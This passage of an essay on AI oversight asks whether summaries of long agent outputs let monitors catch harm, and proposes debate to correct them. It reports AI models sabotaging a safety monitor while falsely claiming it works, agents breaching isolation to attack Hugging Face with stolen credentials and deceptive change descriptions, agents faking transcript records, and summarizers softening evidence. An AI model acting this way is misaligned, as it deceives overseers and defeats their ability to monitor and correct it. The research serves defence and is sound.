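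On 52 tasks, a gain of 13 per cent is at most about seven tasks. The score also counts only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100 per cent. It is unclear whether summaries caused more false alarms. Each task had a limit of 15 steps, far fewer than in records too long for people to read, and the agents had openly harmful instructions. The result suggests that a monitor can recognise a purpose more easily from a sequence of steps than from the individual steps, but it gives little idea of how much information a long chain of summaries would lose.

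### A warning lost on the way up

Even obvious evidence can disappear when an AI merges summaries. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. In one example, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made two of the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor worked again.

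An automated auditor, an AI that stages situations to see how other models behave, tested these three models and two harmless ones. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, each with a summary and scores, and then an overall report on each model. A human auditor who didn't know which models were saboteurs used this material to classify all five correctly within two hours. On their own, the automated auditor's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

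The summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports on two of the three saboteurs left it out, and the average scores of these two models looked like those of the harmless ones. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that other erratic behaviour obscured the sabotage, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. They say all three saboteurs would have been easy to find if the comparison models had behaved better.

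An average can hide a few serious cases. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for harm and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, which is lower than the average for a harmless model that scores 2.1 on every transcript.

The human auditor got around this by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. That works when at least one transcript looks alarming. In the dose program, the weight form and the dose formula would both get low scores, so a reviewer who started with the most suspicious files would have no reason to read them. When each piece looks harmless by itself, the summaries have to include ordinary facts, such as units, as well as warnings.

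### A summarizer that might mislead

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in a security test at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes what three outside researchers could learn about the attack in six days at OpenAI.

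The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They left most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often passed work to other agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the researchers could check only part of the analysis too.

Some of the errors the researchers caught were simple. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. Another error was subtler. An attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the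 first account might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A summarizer reading the dose program could similarly repeat a comment in the weight form such as "weight ready for dosing". An AI hiding the mismatch could write such comments on purpose. Because of a related risk, Sumers and colleagues kept their summarizer's exact instructions secret to make attacks on it harder.

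The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of investigator, since about 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of it. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In roughly 7 per cent of them, agents had faked parts of the record to show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. If an agent had faked its record more skilfully, even a perfect summary of the transcript would have repeated the deception.

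METR nevertheless says that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. It had to either rely on summaries it could not fully trust or leave most of the material unread.

Neither the audit nor METR's investigation tested harm spread across pieces that each look harmless. The saboteurs and the attacking agents did things that anyone reading the right passage would recognise as hostile. Summarizers left out or softened even this evidence, so there is little reason to expect them to keep a harmless-looking piece unless someone asks for it.

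### Letting debaters correct the summary

Sumers and colleagues, like METR, relied on people to check summaries against the originals. A debate could do much of this checking, because a debater who has read the whole output can show the judge a passage that the summary misstates or omits. The procedure described here is an inference from their methods and from the rules for composition chains, and none of these groups tested it. The closest proposal is Irving and colleagues' idea that one debater summarizes the evidence and the other challenges any part of the summary.

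It could run as follows:

1. An AI other than the author of the output summarizes every piece and merges the summaries.
2. The judge reads the top summary.
3. The accuser picks a statement in the summary and quotes a passage that contradicts it, or quotes a passage that the summary left out and explains how it would change the verdict.
4. The defender can quote other passages in reply.
5. If the judge accepts the correction, she adds it to the summary.
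6. Once the debaters have finished, she decides from the corrected summary whether the output is harmful.

When the top summary contains a false statement, the accuser can use the levels below it to prove the error. Suppose the summary says "all weights are in kilograms". The accuser first shows the judge the group summary behind that statement. If it makes the same claim, the accuser moves down to the summary of the weight form, and then to the form itself with a patient's record. At some level, the text fails to support the summary above it. With three levels, the judge makes at most three comparisons between short texts. The debate about prime numbers narrowed in the same way.

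Omissions can't be narrowed down this way, because every summary leaves out nearly all the detail, and a missing detail doesn't prove that any level misrepresents the text below it. "Stores the child's weight" is a reasonable summary of the weight form, even without the unit. The accuser therefore has to show that the omission matters, which takes two corrections for the dose program. The first adds "in pounds" to what the form stores, and the second adds "in kilograms" to what the formula needs. Either correction alone would look like a quibble, but the pharmacist can see the danger once she has both.

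At this point the corrections have become a short composition chain. The accuser still has to supply the remaining links, and the usual rules for challenging a link apply. But from the summary, the judge also knows that the program has a weight form, a dose formula and a dose limit, and so can understand why the accuser chose these files and ask about parts that neither debater has mentioned.

The number of corrections needs a limit, because an accuser who restored every omitted detail would turn the summary back into 200 files. One option is to allow only a few and reward the accuser only for those that change the verdict. This would discourage the quibbling that Kenton and colleagues saw in trained critics.

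A second AI needs a reason to disagree with the first. METR's second analysis agent reviewed a misleading account and suggested an even milder one. An accuser in a debate would have had an incentive to quote the malicious change next to the attacker's harmless description of it. The accuser should preferably be a different model from both the summarizer and the output's author, so that they are less likely to share a blind spot or cooperate. Neither precaution helps if the author has falsified the record, since the accuser would be quoting the false text.

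Corrections could also make judges too suspicious. In a sound program, the weight form may store weights in pounds while another file converts them, and a summary that omits both facts gives the judge the right impression. An accuser could truthfully add "in pounds" and leave out the conversion, making the summary more detailed but more misleading. An experiment on this kind of debate should include sound programs with incomplete summaries and count how many the accuser persuades the judge to reject.
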